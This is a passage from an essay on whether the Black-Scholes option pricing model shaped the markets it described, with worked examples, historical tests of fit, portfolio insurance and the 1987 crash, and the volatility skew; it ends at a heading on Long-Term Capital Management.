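A trader could use this sheet without following the mathematics or even agreeing with the theory. She found the row for the current share price and compared the values in it with other traders' asking prices. Whoever prepared the sheet had to choose a volatility for each share, so traders who used the same sheets shared a volatility estimate as well as a formula.

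Suppose a share trades at $100. An option with a $100 strike trades at $10.45, an implied volatility of 20%, and one with a $110 strike trades at $8.03, which implies 25%. By the model's standard, the $110 option is expensive relative to the $100 option, so the trader sells $110 options on 1,000 shares for $8,030 and buys $100 options on 700 shares for $7,315. She uses the hedge ratios to choose these quantities so that small movements in the share price hardly affect her. If the share rises by $1, she loses about $450 on the options she sold and gains about $446 on the ones she bought.

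She is waiting for the two implied volatilities to converge. If they meet at 20%, the $110 option falls to $6.04 and she makes $1,990 on the options she sold. If they meet at 25%, the $100 option rises to $12.34 and she makes about $1,320 on the options she bought. She profits either way, so she doesn't need to know which volatility is right.

This kind of trade, called a spread, carries risk because the two sides offset each other only for small movements in the share price. If she did nothing for a year and the share ended at $150, she would owe $40,000 on the options she had sold and collect $35,000 on the others. Even with the $715 she took in at the start, she would lose about $4,300. To avoid this, she has to keep adjusting her position as the price moves.

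Her trades also affect prices. Selling the $110 option pushes its price down, and buying the $100 option pushes its price up. If enough traders do the same, the two implied volatilities converge, as the model's key test requires. This is the most direct way that using the model could have made it more accurate. MacKenzie reports that market makers, the exchange members who are always ready to buy and sell, used Black's sheets in this way. That use is enough to establish generic performativity, but establishing Barnesian performativity requires statistical evidence that these trades moved prices towards the model.

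According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the older options dealers had relied mostly on intuition and experience, and younger traders with mathematical models soon replaced them. In 1975 the exchange officially adopted Black-Scholes for its computerized price reporting, so even traders who had never bought a sheet from Black would have encountered the model in the exchange's reports.

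### The charge of gambling

Options had long had a bad reputation because many people saw them as gambling. A small sum spent on options can bring a large profit if the share price moves the right way. Britain banned options in 1734 and again in 1834, France banned them in 1806, and Illinois banned them in 1874. Traders in Britain and France widely ignored the bans. After the crash of 1929, the United States came close to banning options altogether.

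The people who planned the Chicago exchange in the late 1960s and early 1970s met the same objection. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie in 1999 that Black-Scholes "was really what enabled the exchange to thrive". He recalled that the formula had made options look like a matter of hedging and efficient pricing, and that he never again heard anyone link them to gambling. If a seller can calculate an option's value and hedge the risk, dealing in options looks more like selling insurance than gambling.

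Rissman was well placed to know, but he was speaking more than 25 years later, and he described his view of the formula's effect on regulators as his own judgement. The timing also limits how much of the market's growth the formula can explain. By the SEC Historical Society's account, Black and Scholes published their paper a few months after the exchange opened. By the summer of 1973, the exchange was already doing six times the business of the old options dealers. Black and Scholes had been circulating drafts since 1970, so some of the people involved may have known of the idea, but a newly published formula is unlikely to have caused that first surge in trading. Mixon (2009) concludes that the opening of exchanges directly caused the growth in options trading and that the model had a supporting role.

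The formula probably did more to keep the trading going. Earlier booms in options had usually died out, arguably because options were so expensive that buyers could seldom use them at a profit. MacKenzie argues that the formula and its hedging method gave sellers the confidence to charge less, and that lower prices helped the exchanges grow. If so, this is effective performativity, because the model changed the number of people trading options. A busier market is also closer to the one Black and Scholes assumed, where anyone can trade easily at any time.

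### Borrowing to hedge

Black and Scholes assumed that traders could borrow the full price of a share. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T, which limits borrowing to buy shares, made this illegal for ordinary investors in the United States. The limit was a particular nuisance for options market makers, who needed to hold many shares to hedge the options they had sold.

In his 2003 article, MacKenzie reported that regulators had exempted market makers from this limit, letting them buy shares entirely with borrowed money as long as they held about as many as the model's hedge ratio required. He called this a "delightfully direct loop of performativity", since the model had helped make one of its own assumptions true. His only source for this was work by Yuval Millo that had not yet been published.

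Official documents suggest that the rules changed slowly. The Federal Reserve Board's *Board seeks public comment on proposed amendment to Regulation T* (1976) proposed a change to help options market makers obtain stock. Nearly three years later, in *Extension of public comment period on revision to Regulation T* (1979), the Board was still asking for comments on a revision that affected market makers. The exchange had been open for six years by then, so the revision cannot explain earlier changes in option prices.

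Separate rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) determine how much capital a firm must hold against possible losses, and in the 1970s they did not follow the model closely either. In a position called a conversion, for example, a trader owns a share, holds a put with a strike price of $100, and has sold a call with the same strike price and expiry date. At expiry the three together are worth $100 whatever the share price is, so the position carries almost no risk. Yet the SEC's study of the options market (1978, copy kept by the SEC Historical Society) found that the capital rule for market makers' clearing firms counted only the call as a hedge for the share and treated the put as a separate, uncovered position.

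Regulators have since brought option models into the rules on trading. The SEC's current capital rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires option-pricing calculations to take into account the time left until expiry, the volatility of the asset and current interest rates, among other factors. These three are all inputs to the Black-Scholes formula. According to the current text in the eCFR, Regulation T no longer applies to accounts under an SEC-approved system of portfolio margining, which sets borrowing limits according to the combined risk of all a customer's positions. The use of models in regulation eased some of the restrictions that the models had assumed away, but the strongest evidence for this comes from well after the exchange's early years.

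### Which assumptions became truer

Black and Scholes assumed what they called "ideal conditions" in the market, meaning simplified ones, as when physicists ignore friction. MacKenzie points out that "ideal" can also mean the way things ought to be, and that from the early 1970s a growing number of economists, though not Black and Scholes, campaigned for such markets. Merton later wrote that "reality will eventually imitate theory".

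| Assumption | Situation in 1973 | Later change | How far the model was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading costs nothing | Commissions were high everywhere | Costs fell a long way | Partly, for large banks; otherwise mostly other causes |
| Traders can borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate | Regulation T forbade it, and lenders charged more than the riskless rate | Limits eased for hedged positions | Partly, through rules that use option models |
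| Short sellers face no penalty | Lenders of shares kept the proceeds of the sale and most or all of the interest | Penalties became lighter | Little direct evidence |
| Share prices follow a continuous random walk with a bell-curve distribution of returns | A rough approximation | No closer to the truth | None |

MacKenzie attributes the fall in trading costs partly to better technology and partly to the free-market campaigners, both of which would have been at work without an option formula. The model's own contribution is clearest at large investment banks, which hold thousands of options and similar contracts. A bank can use the model and its successors to break down the risk of each contract and see how much of it other contracts cancel out. It then has to hedge only the remaining risk, which is often small, so it trades much less than if it hedged each contract separately. MacKenzie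 concludes that the assumption of zero trading costs is now close to true for the largest banks, in part because they use the theory.

Short selling means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Thorp's experience shows how much the rules on short selling could affect an option's price. By 1967 he was using his own formula, which was identical to Black and Scholes's except that it left out the step that converts the option's value at expiry into its value today. In the warrant markets he knew, the broker held all the money from a short sale, so the seller could not earn interest on it. In the worked example, Thorp's version would give a price of $10.99 instead of $10.45. His version was the better guide under those rules. As short sellers gained better access to their money, the Black-Scholes price became more accurate, and it would have done so even if no trader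 had ever used the formula.

No change in regulations could make the model's assumption about share prices true. The model assumes that prices move in small steps, which gives traders time to adjust their hedges. Suppose the share in the worked example closes at $100 and opens the next morning at $80. The trader gains $8.59 on each option she sold, because it is now worth only $1.86, but she loses $12.74 on the 0.637 of a share she held as a hedge. Overall, she loses about $4.15 on an option she sold for $10.45, and she had no chance to adjust the hedge before the price fell. Widespread use of the model did not rule out such jumps, and on 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by about a fifth in a single day.

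## Did use of the model cause prices to fit it?

Before the 1987 crash, option prices in Chicago came to fit the Black-Scholes model closely. Traders may have caused this by using the model, which would make it a case of Barnesian performativity. But the new exchange might have had the same effect without any formula, and some historians think traders already priced options in much the same way a century earlier.

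### The tests of fit

Black and Scholes published the first test themselves, in 1972. They used the diaries of one broker in the small New York market where dealers arranged options privately. The diaries listed all the option contracts written for his customers. MacKenzie reports that they found only an approximate fit. Sellers generally got higher prices than the formula gave, and the size of the error depended on how volatile the share was.

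Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, then tested prices from the early days of the Chicago exchange in a 1977 paper. These fitted the formula worse than the New York prices had. The result is important for MacKenzie's argument because it suggests that the model did not simply describe an existing pattern.

Mark Rubinstein published the most thorough test in 1985. He used every reported trade and quote for the 30 most active groups of options in Chicago between August 1976 and August 1978. In essence, he tested the model's key prediction that options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility at every strike price. According to MacKenzie, the discrepancies by this time were too small to matter economically.

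The line wasn't perfectly flat, though. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon 2009) reports Rubinstein's finding that at any given time the line tended to slope the same way for different shares, and that the direction changed over time. Random errors would not produce this pattern, so something besides the model was affecting prices, even when the fit was good.

It is hard to say how much the fit improved. According to Athenarium's blog post *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, call options were early on "maybe 30-40 percent overvalued" by the model's standard, and by 1986 typical deviations for options on a share index were below 1%. The first figure is a rough estimate, and index options only began trading in 1983, so the two figures don't show how the same gap changed over time.

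### Whether the formula was simply right

The economist Stephen Ross wrote in 1987 that option pricing theory was the most successful theory in economics, judged by how well it explained the data. On this view, prices fitted the formula because the formula was correct and traders learned it.

If calling the model correct means that prices followed the formula all along, Galai's result counts against that claim. If it means that traders learned from the formula what options were worth and changed their prices to match, it is hardly a rival explanation, because their use of the model would still have made prices fit it. MacKenzie's definition of Barnesian performativity does not require the model to be wrong.

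A real rival explanation would have to be that traders would have arrived at the same prices by the late 1970s without the published formula. This is not absurd, since Thorp already had nearly the same formula in 1967 and was making money from warrants. Other traders might have worked out something similar once there was a busy exchange to profit from. If so, generic performativity would still hold, because traders did use the published formula, but the formula would only have sped up a change in prices that was coming anyway.

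Widespread use doesn't always improve a model's fit. Healy (2006), in *The Scottish Verdict*, points out that investors also adopted the Capital Asset Pricing Model without improving its fit with the data, although index funds did make its prediction about what investors hold less inaccurate. This may be partly because the model depends on the return investors expect from the whole market, which nobody can observe. An options trader, by contrast, can see that two options on one share have different implied volatilities, and can profit by selling one and buying the other. This gives some support to MacKenzie's emphasis on arbitrage rather than the authority of economists.

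### The opening of the exchange

Mixon's study provides the most direct evidence that the exchange itself changed prices. He compared options' implied volatility with realised volatility, which is how much the share price actually varied. If implied volatility was much higher, buyers paid much more than the price the formula gives when realised volatility is used.

| Options on | Period | Average gap (percentage points) |
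|---|---|---|
| 17 American shares, mostly railroads | 1873–75 | 25.0 |
| McDonald's | From 1971 until the exchange opened in 1973 | 16.2 |
| McDonald's | From the opening until 1990 | 1.2 |
| 20 American shares | 2001–04 | 5.3 |

One small railroad, the Boston, Hartford & Erie, inflates the average for the 1870s because its options implied a volatility of 251%. Without that railroad, the gap was about 16 points, similar to the gap for McDonald's a century later. Most of the McDonald's gap disappeared soon after the exchange opened.

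The gap did not shrink before the opening, even though drafts of the Black-Scholes paper were already circulating. Mixon also saw no clear break around the time of a well-known *Wall Street Journal* advertisement for a Texas Instruments calculator that traders could use to calculate Black-Scholes prices. He found some sign that the gap shrank further after the Regulation T margin for options market makers was cut from 50% to 25%. But he thinks the timing may have been a coincidence, because McDonald's shares were steadying at the same time after losing over 40% in a year.

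Data from one company is weak evidence. The early figures also come from prices that dealers advertised to the public, while the later ones come from trading on the exchange. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the difference between dealers' asking prices and the prices traders paid.

An exchange would be likely to make options cheaper because more people could sell them. In the nineteenth-century market, a few wealthy speculators sold the options, and small customers were only allowed to buy. The sellers bore the risk that the share price would move a long way, and they charged for it. Mixon argues that this charge fell once more people were able and willing to sell.

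Mixon credits the exchange but still concludes that Barnesian performativity occurred, citing the sharp drop in prices towards Black-Scholes values as soon as the exchange opened. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the drop came so quickly that few traders can have been using the formula, which was only just being published. We would expect the same drop if the exchange had lowered prices by itself.

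But Mixon's evidence doesn't refute MacKenzie either, because it concerns the general level of implied volatility, whereas Rubinstein's test compares options with each other. Suppose two options on the same share imply volatilities of 45% and 40%. If more people start selling options, the implied volatilities might fall to 35% and 30%, which is closer to how much the share really moves, but the gap between them is the same. A trader who sells the first option and buys the second helps to narrow the gap without necessarily lowering the general level. The exchange could therefore be the main reason that options became cheaper, and the model the main reason that their prices became consistent with each other. Mixon's results cast doubt on Barnesian performativity only as an explanation of the general price level, and they don't affect the case for generic or effective performativity.

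In *Turning Financial Markets Inside Out*, Muellerleile (2013) offers another alternative to MacKenzie's account, arguing that Chicago's urban and economic geography played a key role in the development of derivatives. This is relevant to why the market grew there and how much of that growth the model caused, but it doesn't explain why implied volatilities converged.

Cheaper trading could have helped market prices and the model's prices converge. Healy lists several changes under way at the time, including easier credit, faster computers and communications, and the end of fixed brokers' commissions. When each trade costs less, smaller discrepancies are worth exploiting. But traders still needed a way to recognise a discrepancy. Without a formula or a good rule of thumb, someone who sees one option selling for $10.45 and another, with a higher strike price, for $8.03 cannot tell whether the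 second is relatively expensive.

### How traders priced options before 1973

Traders had rules of thumb for pricing options long before Black and Scholes. In New York in the 1870s, an option normally cost $1 a share plus commission, and dealers varied the strike price instead. A call quoted at "1 1/8" gave the right to buy at $1.125 above the current share price. For a more volatile share, the dealer set the strike price further from the current price.

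Mixon found that these dealers allowed for differences in volatility between shares about as consistently as modern traders do, but responded more slowly to news. An option's implied volatility in a given week depended almost entirely on its level the week before, and hardly at all on how much the share had recently moved. In the data for 2001–04, recent movements had about five times as much influence.

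In 1997, Joseph Kairys and Nicholas Valerio studied the same 1870s quotes and concluded that the options were too expensive compared with prices from a modern theoretical model. Mixon agrees that they were expensive but objects that modern options often look overpriced by this measure too. He estimates that a one-month option on a share with 30% volatility would have had an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s and 36% on a modern exchange. If the share price were $100, ignoring interest, the option would have cost $6.21 then and $4.14 now, compared with $3.45 if it were priced using the share's own 30% volatility.

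Kairys and Valerio's result is compatible with every level of performativity, because if prices were far from the formula before anyone used it, its users had more to change. Mixon's finding that the old dealers followed many of the same patterns is harder to reconcile with the claim that the model transformed how people price options. It limits what effect the model can have had, but doesn't show that it had none.

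Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, used daily prices of warrants on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange from 1909 to 1922, along with one broker's quotes for call options from 1908 to 1911. They conclude that investors had an "intuitive grasp" of what determines the price of these contracts. A trader with an intuitive grasp can know that more volatility should mean a higher price without knowing how much higher. The finding is therefore compatible with Barnesian performativity, since a formula could still have made prices more accurate.

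A study of metals trading in London gives less reason to think that use of the model caused prices to fit it. *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) compared the prices the economist John Maynard Keynes paid for metal options between 1921 and 1931 with Black-Scholes values. The average error was 15%, which is similar to modern times and a third to a half of what the studies of the 1870s and of Johannesburg imply. The prices also responded to changes in volatility as much as modern prices do. Chambers and Saleuddin suggest that prices may have fit better partly because traders could more easily sell both the options and the underlying metal futures.

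This is the best evidence that a market can price options close to Black-Scholes values without the formula. It seriously weakens any claim that prices would have stayed far from those values if Black and Scholes had never published. It doesn't show that Chicago traders arrived at their prices the same way, and they certainly used the formula, so generic performativity is unaffected. The study also concerns one investor's purchases, and it mainly tests the level of prices, not whether they were consistent across strike prices.

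Traders in London had been writing about their methods for decades. The best-known account is Leonard Higgins's *The Put-and-Call* (1902). According to Quantpedia's *Option Pricing Methods in the Late 19th Century*, Higgins began with a straddle, a call and a put at the same strike price, which pays out whichever way the share moves. He priced it from the average size of the share's past movements, plus charges for risk and other things. He then used that price to work out prices for calls and puts with slightly different strikes.

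Without the extra charges, this method gives almost the same price as the Black-Scholes formula. If a $100 share has 30% volatility and its returns follow a bell curve, it moves up or down by an average of about $6.91 over a month. A straddle should therefore cost about $6.91, and the call, which is half of the straddle, about $3.45. The Black-Scholes price is the same, ignoring interest. So a trader didn't need the formula to find the basic value of a simple option with a strike price equal to the current share price. The formula was more useful for options with strike prices well above or below the share price, and for working out how to change the hedge as the share price moved.

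Some traders hedged too. A 1902 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Mixon reported that London dealers who sold a call immediately bought half the shares it covered. In the example above, the Black-Scholes hedge ratio is 0.52. The article doesn't mention any later adjustments, and it says New York dealers did not usually hedge.

Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, take Higgins's book as an account of established practice and argue that such practical knowledge can shape markets just as academic models can. They accept performativity but deny that any single model could be its only source. It is less clear how many traders worked as Higgins recommended. Mixon notes that Higgins himself admitted that traders did not follow formal methods like his in practice.

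If most traders did have good rules of thumb, printed sheets may only have given them prices they would have charged anyway. That would weaken the case for both effective and Barnesian performativity, though not for generic performativity. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford prefer a broad version of the thesis, but it is difficult to test. If every kind of knowledge in a market helps to perform it, no pattern of prices could be evidence against the claim.

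Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb go further in *Option Traders Use (Very) Sophisticated Heuristics, Never the Black–Scholes–Merton Formula* (2011), arguing that traders relied on rules of thumb both before and after 1973. They also argue that a trader who enters a different volatility for each strike price isn't using the model, which assumes that a share has only one. Only this objection threatens even generic performativity, and in that form it is too strong. Market makers in Chicago did use Black's sheets, and those looking for spreads worked with a single volatility for each share, as the model requires. Haug and Taleb's argument is more convincing as a warning that a trader may have the formula on her screen and still rely mainly on judgement.

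### MacKenzie's answer and Healy's verdict

MacKenzie accepts that the model was only one of several causes. His main argument for its influence, which Healy quotes at length, is that traders seeking spreads and researchers testing the model were both looking for options that lay off the flat line. By trading those options, traders who used the model helped it pass Rubinstein's test.

This argument explains why the line would be flat, and the others do not. Cheaper trading and an organised exchange are reasons to expect lower prices and fewer obvious mistakes, but not a flat line in particular. Well-informed traders would not necessarily produce one either, because real share prices sometimes jump and their volatility changes, which can justify charging relatively more for options at some strike prices than at others. Mixon found sloping lines in both the 1870s and 2001–04. If the line was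 unusually flat in the late 1970s, a likely reason is that many traders were using a model that predicts a flat line. The case would be stronger if the slope had disappeared in those years, but it was small and changed direction.

Healy finds the mechanism interesting because it doesn't require traders to change their beliefs or their motive, which was to make money both before and after the formula existed. But he thinks it explains only a small part of what happened. Much of what MacKenzie describes away from the trading floor looks to him like ordinary politics and institution-building, which sociologists could explain without the idea of performativity.

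The title of Healy's essay refers to "not proven", a verdict that let Scottish juries acquit someone without declaring them innocent. He thinks MacKenzie himself leans towards this verdict at crucial points. MacKenzie believes the evidence on balance favours performativity, but also writes that "there is no way of being certain" that using the models improved their fit. "Not proven" seems about right for the Barnesian claim, though the evidence is better for the flat line than for the fall in prices.

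Brisset (2017) argues in *On Performativity* that the model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never matched the theory behind it. He is right about the theory, since using the formula did nothing to stop share prices from jumping. But MacKenzie's definition only requires the market to become more like the model's description of it. Option prices could partly fit the model for a decade while one of its basic assumptions remained false, so Brisset's argument counts only against a complete match.

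### A comparison without the model

To settle the question, a researcher would need two exchanges that opened on the same day, with the same rules and with options on similar shares. Traders at only one of them would know the formula. No one could be allowed to trade on both, because they would buy options where they were cheap and sell them where they were expensive, which would spread the model's prices to the other exchange.

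The researcher would record implied volatilities at both exchanges from the first day. If the line flattened only where traders had the formula, MacKenzie would be right about spreading. If it flattened equally at both, experience or cheap trading would explain it better. If options became cheaper at both exchanges but the line flattened at only one, MacKenzie would be right about the flat line and Mixon about the price level.

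There is no clean historical comparison between options markets with and without the formula. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in the year the formula was published, and anyone could read it. Later exchanges opened when it was already well known. The old New York market soon declined, and most of its surviving records are brokers' quotations rather than trade prices. Markets that clearly didn't use the formula, such as New York's in the 1870s, differed from Chicago's in so many other ways that nobody can isolate the formula's effect.

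Comparing shares within the Chicago exchange would be more practical. If Black's sheets covered some shares earlier than others, and records of the dates survived, a researcher could check whether the line flattened first for the shares covered earlier. This would not be conclusive, because Black might have started with the shares whose options traded most, and competition among traders might have flattened those lines first even without the sheets.

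## Why the fit broke down after 1987

The flat line of implied volatilities that Rubinstein found in the late 1970s disappeared after the stock market crash of October 1987. One explanation is that the option model helped cause the crash through portfolio insurance, a method of protecting share portfolios. If so, the model helped end the fit between its predictions and option prices after helping to produce it.

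### Imitating a put option

Someone who owns shares can use a put, an option to sell, as insurance. Suppose an investor has $100 in a fund that tracks a share index, and the index stands at 100. If she owns a one-year put with a strike price of $100, she will have at least $100 at the end of the year and will keep any gains. With interest at 5% and volatility at 20%, the Black-Scholes price of this put is $5.57, which is a lot to pay every year.

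In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, realised that investors could get much the same protection without buying a put. His idea, as MacKenzie and Bamford recount in New Left Review, was to copy a put by trading as the Black-Scholes model prescribes. The investor sells a fraction 1 − N(d₁) of her holding, where N(d₁) is the model's hedge ratio, and keeps the proceeds in cash. With the index at 100, N(d₁) is 0.637, so she sells about 36%.

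If the index then drops quickly to 90, she has to recalculate:

1. ln(90/100) is −0.1054, so d₁ is (−0.1054 + 0.07) / 0.20 = −0.177.
2. Tables of the bell curve give N(−0.177) = 0.43.
3. She should therefore have sold 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, or 57% of her original holding.

A fall of 10% in the index means selling another 21% of the holding. The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Index level | Part of the original holding sold |
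|---|---|
| 110 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 90 | 57% |
| 80 | 78% |

She sells shares after the index falls and buys them back after it rises, so each round trip loses a little money. If volatility turns out to be 20%, these losses add up to roughly the price of the put.

Leland helped set up a firm that sold this service to pension funds and other large investors, and competitors followed. Most of these portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of shares. An index future is a contract whose value rises and falls with a share index, and trading one is quicker and cheaper than trading hundreds of different shares.

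### Many sellers with the same rule

The rule assumes that the investor's own trades don't move the index. This is reasonable for one fund with $60 million in shares, which would sell about $12 million after a 10% fall. By October 1987, however, portfolio insurers were managing between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, according to the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash. Under a typical rule, an insurer had to sell more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, so the insurers together would have to sell at least $12 billion.

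Suppose that insurers sell $1.2 billion of shares after every 1% fall, and that these sales lower prices by another 0.5%. The insurers then sell a further $0.6 billion, which lowers prices by 0.25%, and so on. The total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2%, so news that would have lowered prices by 10% lowers them by 20%. If the first $1.2 billion of sales lowered prices by 1%, each round of sales would trigger another of the same size, and the fall would end only when other investors started buying or the insurers abandoned the rule.

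In this example the insurers have also made their own calculations wrong. They entered a volatility of 20%, but their trading has doubled the size of price movements, so the true figure is now 40%. The model assumes that volatility is a property of the shares and is unaffected by hedging. That is nearly true when few people hedge this way, and it becomes less true as more do.

The insurers also depended on finding buyers. The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity", in which each investor expected to sell quickly at close to the current price, which was impossible if they all tried at once. This illusion may also have helped push share prices up beforehand. Pension funds that bought portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares because they expected to be able to get out.

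### 19 October 1987

The decline began the previous Wednesday. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms identified two triggers, an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had lost about 10%. Under their rules, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders understood the rules and could see that the insurers were behind, so some sold first, hoping to buy back later at lower prices.

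On Monday the Dow fell 22.6%, its worst day ever. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell 20%, and the S&P 500 futures that most insurers used fell 29%. Leland has recalled his firm's futures trader warning his bosses that prices would go to zero if the firm made all the sales the rule required.

The economists Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein, cited by MacKenzie and Bamford, calculated that the fall in the futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ under the model's assumptions. On the model's logarithmic scale, the fall was about 27 times a typical day's movement at 20% volatility.

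But the model's assumption about price movements was false long before anyone used it. On 28 October 1929 the Dow fell 12.8%, which under the model has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ at 20% volatility. Option theory did not introduce crashes to the stock market, so 1987 counts as counterperformativity only if people's use of the theory made the crash worse.

### How much portfolio insurance contributed

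The Task Force put much of the blame on portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds whose customers were withdrawing money. On the Monday, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Index arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between futures and share prices, spread the selling pressure to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares.

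Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures exchanges, disagreed. The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988) examines the theory that insurers and index arbitrageurs drove each other's selling in a "cascade", and rejects it on several grounds:

- Sales by insurers and similar hedgers made up only 10% to 30% of daily trading in S&P 500 futures between 16 and 20 October.
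- On the 19th, their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices.
- Index arbitrage accounted for only about 6% of New York Stock Exchange volume that day and dropped off after 2 p.m.
- Prices did not recover afterwards. A week later the Dow was only 55 points above its close on the 19th.

The CFTC staff concluded that a "massive change in investors' perceptions" had set off the selling. Fund managers also told the staff they would have sold shares if they had not been able to hedge with futures, so banning futures might not have prevented much of the selling.

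The evidence on timing counts against a mechanical cascade, in which each sale by an insurer leads directly to the next fall in prices. It counts less against the Task Force's account, because traders who expected the insurers to sell could have sold at any time of day.

The lack of a recovery is harder to explain away. If insurers had merely pushed prices below what other investors thought shares were worth, those investors should have bought once the pressure eased. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* quotes a possible answer from a 1991 book by the economist Merton Miller, who reported a belief that the public could not distinguish insurers' sales from sales by people acting on information. An investor who mistook a mechanical sale for a sign of bad news might lower her estimate of what shares were worth and see no reason to raise it the following week. Portfolio insurance would then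 have partly caused the change in perceptions, but nobody has measured how many investors made this mistake.

Share prices also fell abroad. London's index was down 10% by midday on the 19th, before New York had opened. Part of that drop was a delayed reaction to New York's fall on Friday, when a hurricane had closed the London market.

*Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, also attributes the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors rather than a single cause. Controversy continued for years afterward, and a roundtable in Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000) opened with the remark that portfolio insurance was still one of the most controversial topics in finance.

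The case for effective performativity is strong, since portfolio insurers sold billions of dollars of shares and futures because they were following a rule derived from the model. Their selling probably also made the fall steeper, which is enough for counterperformativity. How much steeper is unknown, and the evidence doesn't show that the crash wouldn't have happened without portfolio insurance.

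### The volatility skew

After the crash, share-index options with low strike prices had higher implied volatilities than those with high ones. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew, or a "smile" when the line plotting implied volatility against strike price curves upwards at both ends. According to MacKenzie and Bamford, the line has never been flat again.

A modest skew can change prices a lot. Suppose the index is at 100, and a one-year put has a strike price of $80. With interest at 5%, the formula values the put at $0.69 if volatility is 20% and at $2.56 if it is 30%. A seller who uses 20% for options with a strike price of $100 but 30% for this put is charging almost four times what the put would be worth under the formula at 20%.

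The simplest explanation is that traders had learned that crashes happen. A put with a low strike price pays out mainly after a large fall. The Black-Scholes model leaves out sudden jumps, so its price for such a put is too low.

But crash risk alone may not justify the whole skew. In the example, suppose the danger is a sudden fall to 60, after which the put would pay $20. A price of $2.56 would be justified only if the chance of such a fall were about 10% a year, or one 40% crash every decade. Jackwerth concluded in 2000 that the real skew was too large for departures from the bell curve to explain fully. Traders may still have been pricing the options sensibly. People pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back, and investors may likewise pay extra for crash protection because a crash is when they would most need the money.

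MacKenzie and Millo, whose *Constructing a market, performing theory* stresses that performativity has limits, suggested that the skew could be a collective defence. The crash brought so many market makers close to bankruptcy that it threatened the options exchanges. A trader who sold crash protection cheaply would earn money in most years, but if many traders did so, the next crash could destroy the exchange they depended on. Traders who kept the price high would protect one another, much as the exchange's founders had given their time for a benefit that others would share.

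A collective defence of the market is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. A trader who refuses to sell cheap puts may want to protect the exchange or only to avoid her own bankruptcy, and her clearing firm may forbid such sales anyway. Traders turning down sales that were profitable and safe for them but dangerous for the market would be evidence of a collective defence. MacKenzie offered the idea tentatively, and it seems the weakest of the explanations.

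A third reading follows from Brisset's argument that the model never became self-fulfilling. On this view, the skew is a sign that traders knew the model was false, since they could hardly have believed the index had a single volatility while quoting 30% for one option on it and 20% for another. This is convincing for the years after 1987, but it applies less to the years before, when traders may have doubted the model and still brought prices into line with it by trading spreads.

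Brisset's reading is also compatible with the first one, because traders may have rejected the assumption of a single volatility after seeing a crash. Whether this was counterperformativity depends on where their fear of crashes came from. If portfolio insurance made the crash much worse, then the model's use helped to produce the skew. If the crash would have been about as bad anyway, traders just learned that one of the model's assumptions was wrong. Mixon's sloping lines from the 1870s give some support to the idea that traders were returning to a more usual pattern.

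### Three ways a model can undermine itself

MacKenzie and Bamford use the 1987 crash as their example of counterperformativity through hedging. A trader who is hedging can be forced to sell more and more as the price falls, or buy more and more as it rises, which pushes the price further in the same direction. Traders call this a "gamma trap", after gamma, the rate at which the required hedge changes as the price moves.

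Counterperformativity can also arise from gaming, when people exploit a model that someone else uses to judge them, as the house owner did by signing a lease at an inflated rent. MacKenzie and Bamford give the example of credit ratings before the banking crisis of 2007–08, for securities made from pools of mortgages and other debts. Rating agencies let the banks that built these securities download the rating models as software. A bank could then try different mixes of loans until it found the one that paid the most interest and still got a high rating. Since riskier borrowers pay more interest, this was close to a search for the riskiest mix that could still get a high rating.

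Suppose a model treats two groups of borrowers as equally safe because both have defaulted at a rate of 1%. One group pays 6% interest and the other 9%, because lenders know something about the second group that the model leaves out. Every bank picks the second group, lenders look for more borrowers like them, and the 1% figure no longer describes the loans in the pool. In practice, subprime mortgage securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. Banks and lenders gaming the model can't account for all of that difference, because American house prices also collapsed.

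MacKenzie and Bamford's remaining category is deliberate counterperformativity, in which people adopt a model to try to make the world less like it. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every option traded on American exchanges and requires their clearing firms to deposit money, called margin, against possible losses. Under a risk model based on the bell curve, extreme price movements are almost impossible. When one happens, the model's estimate of risk jumps, and so does the margin firms owe. Firms that need cash quickly may have to sell, which moves prices further.

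To prevent this, the corporation adopted a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had promoted in the 1960s, in which extreme events are much more common than under the bell curve. A parameter called alpha sets how common they are. An alpha of 2 gives the bell curve, and lower values make extreme events more frequent. The corporation estimated alpha at about 1.65. Because this model already allows for crashes, a crash hardly changes its estimates, and margin does not suddenly rise. The corporation intended this to make the market safer. The reasoning is sound, but MacKenzie and Bamford offer no evidence that markets became calmer as a result.

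### Long-Term Capital Management

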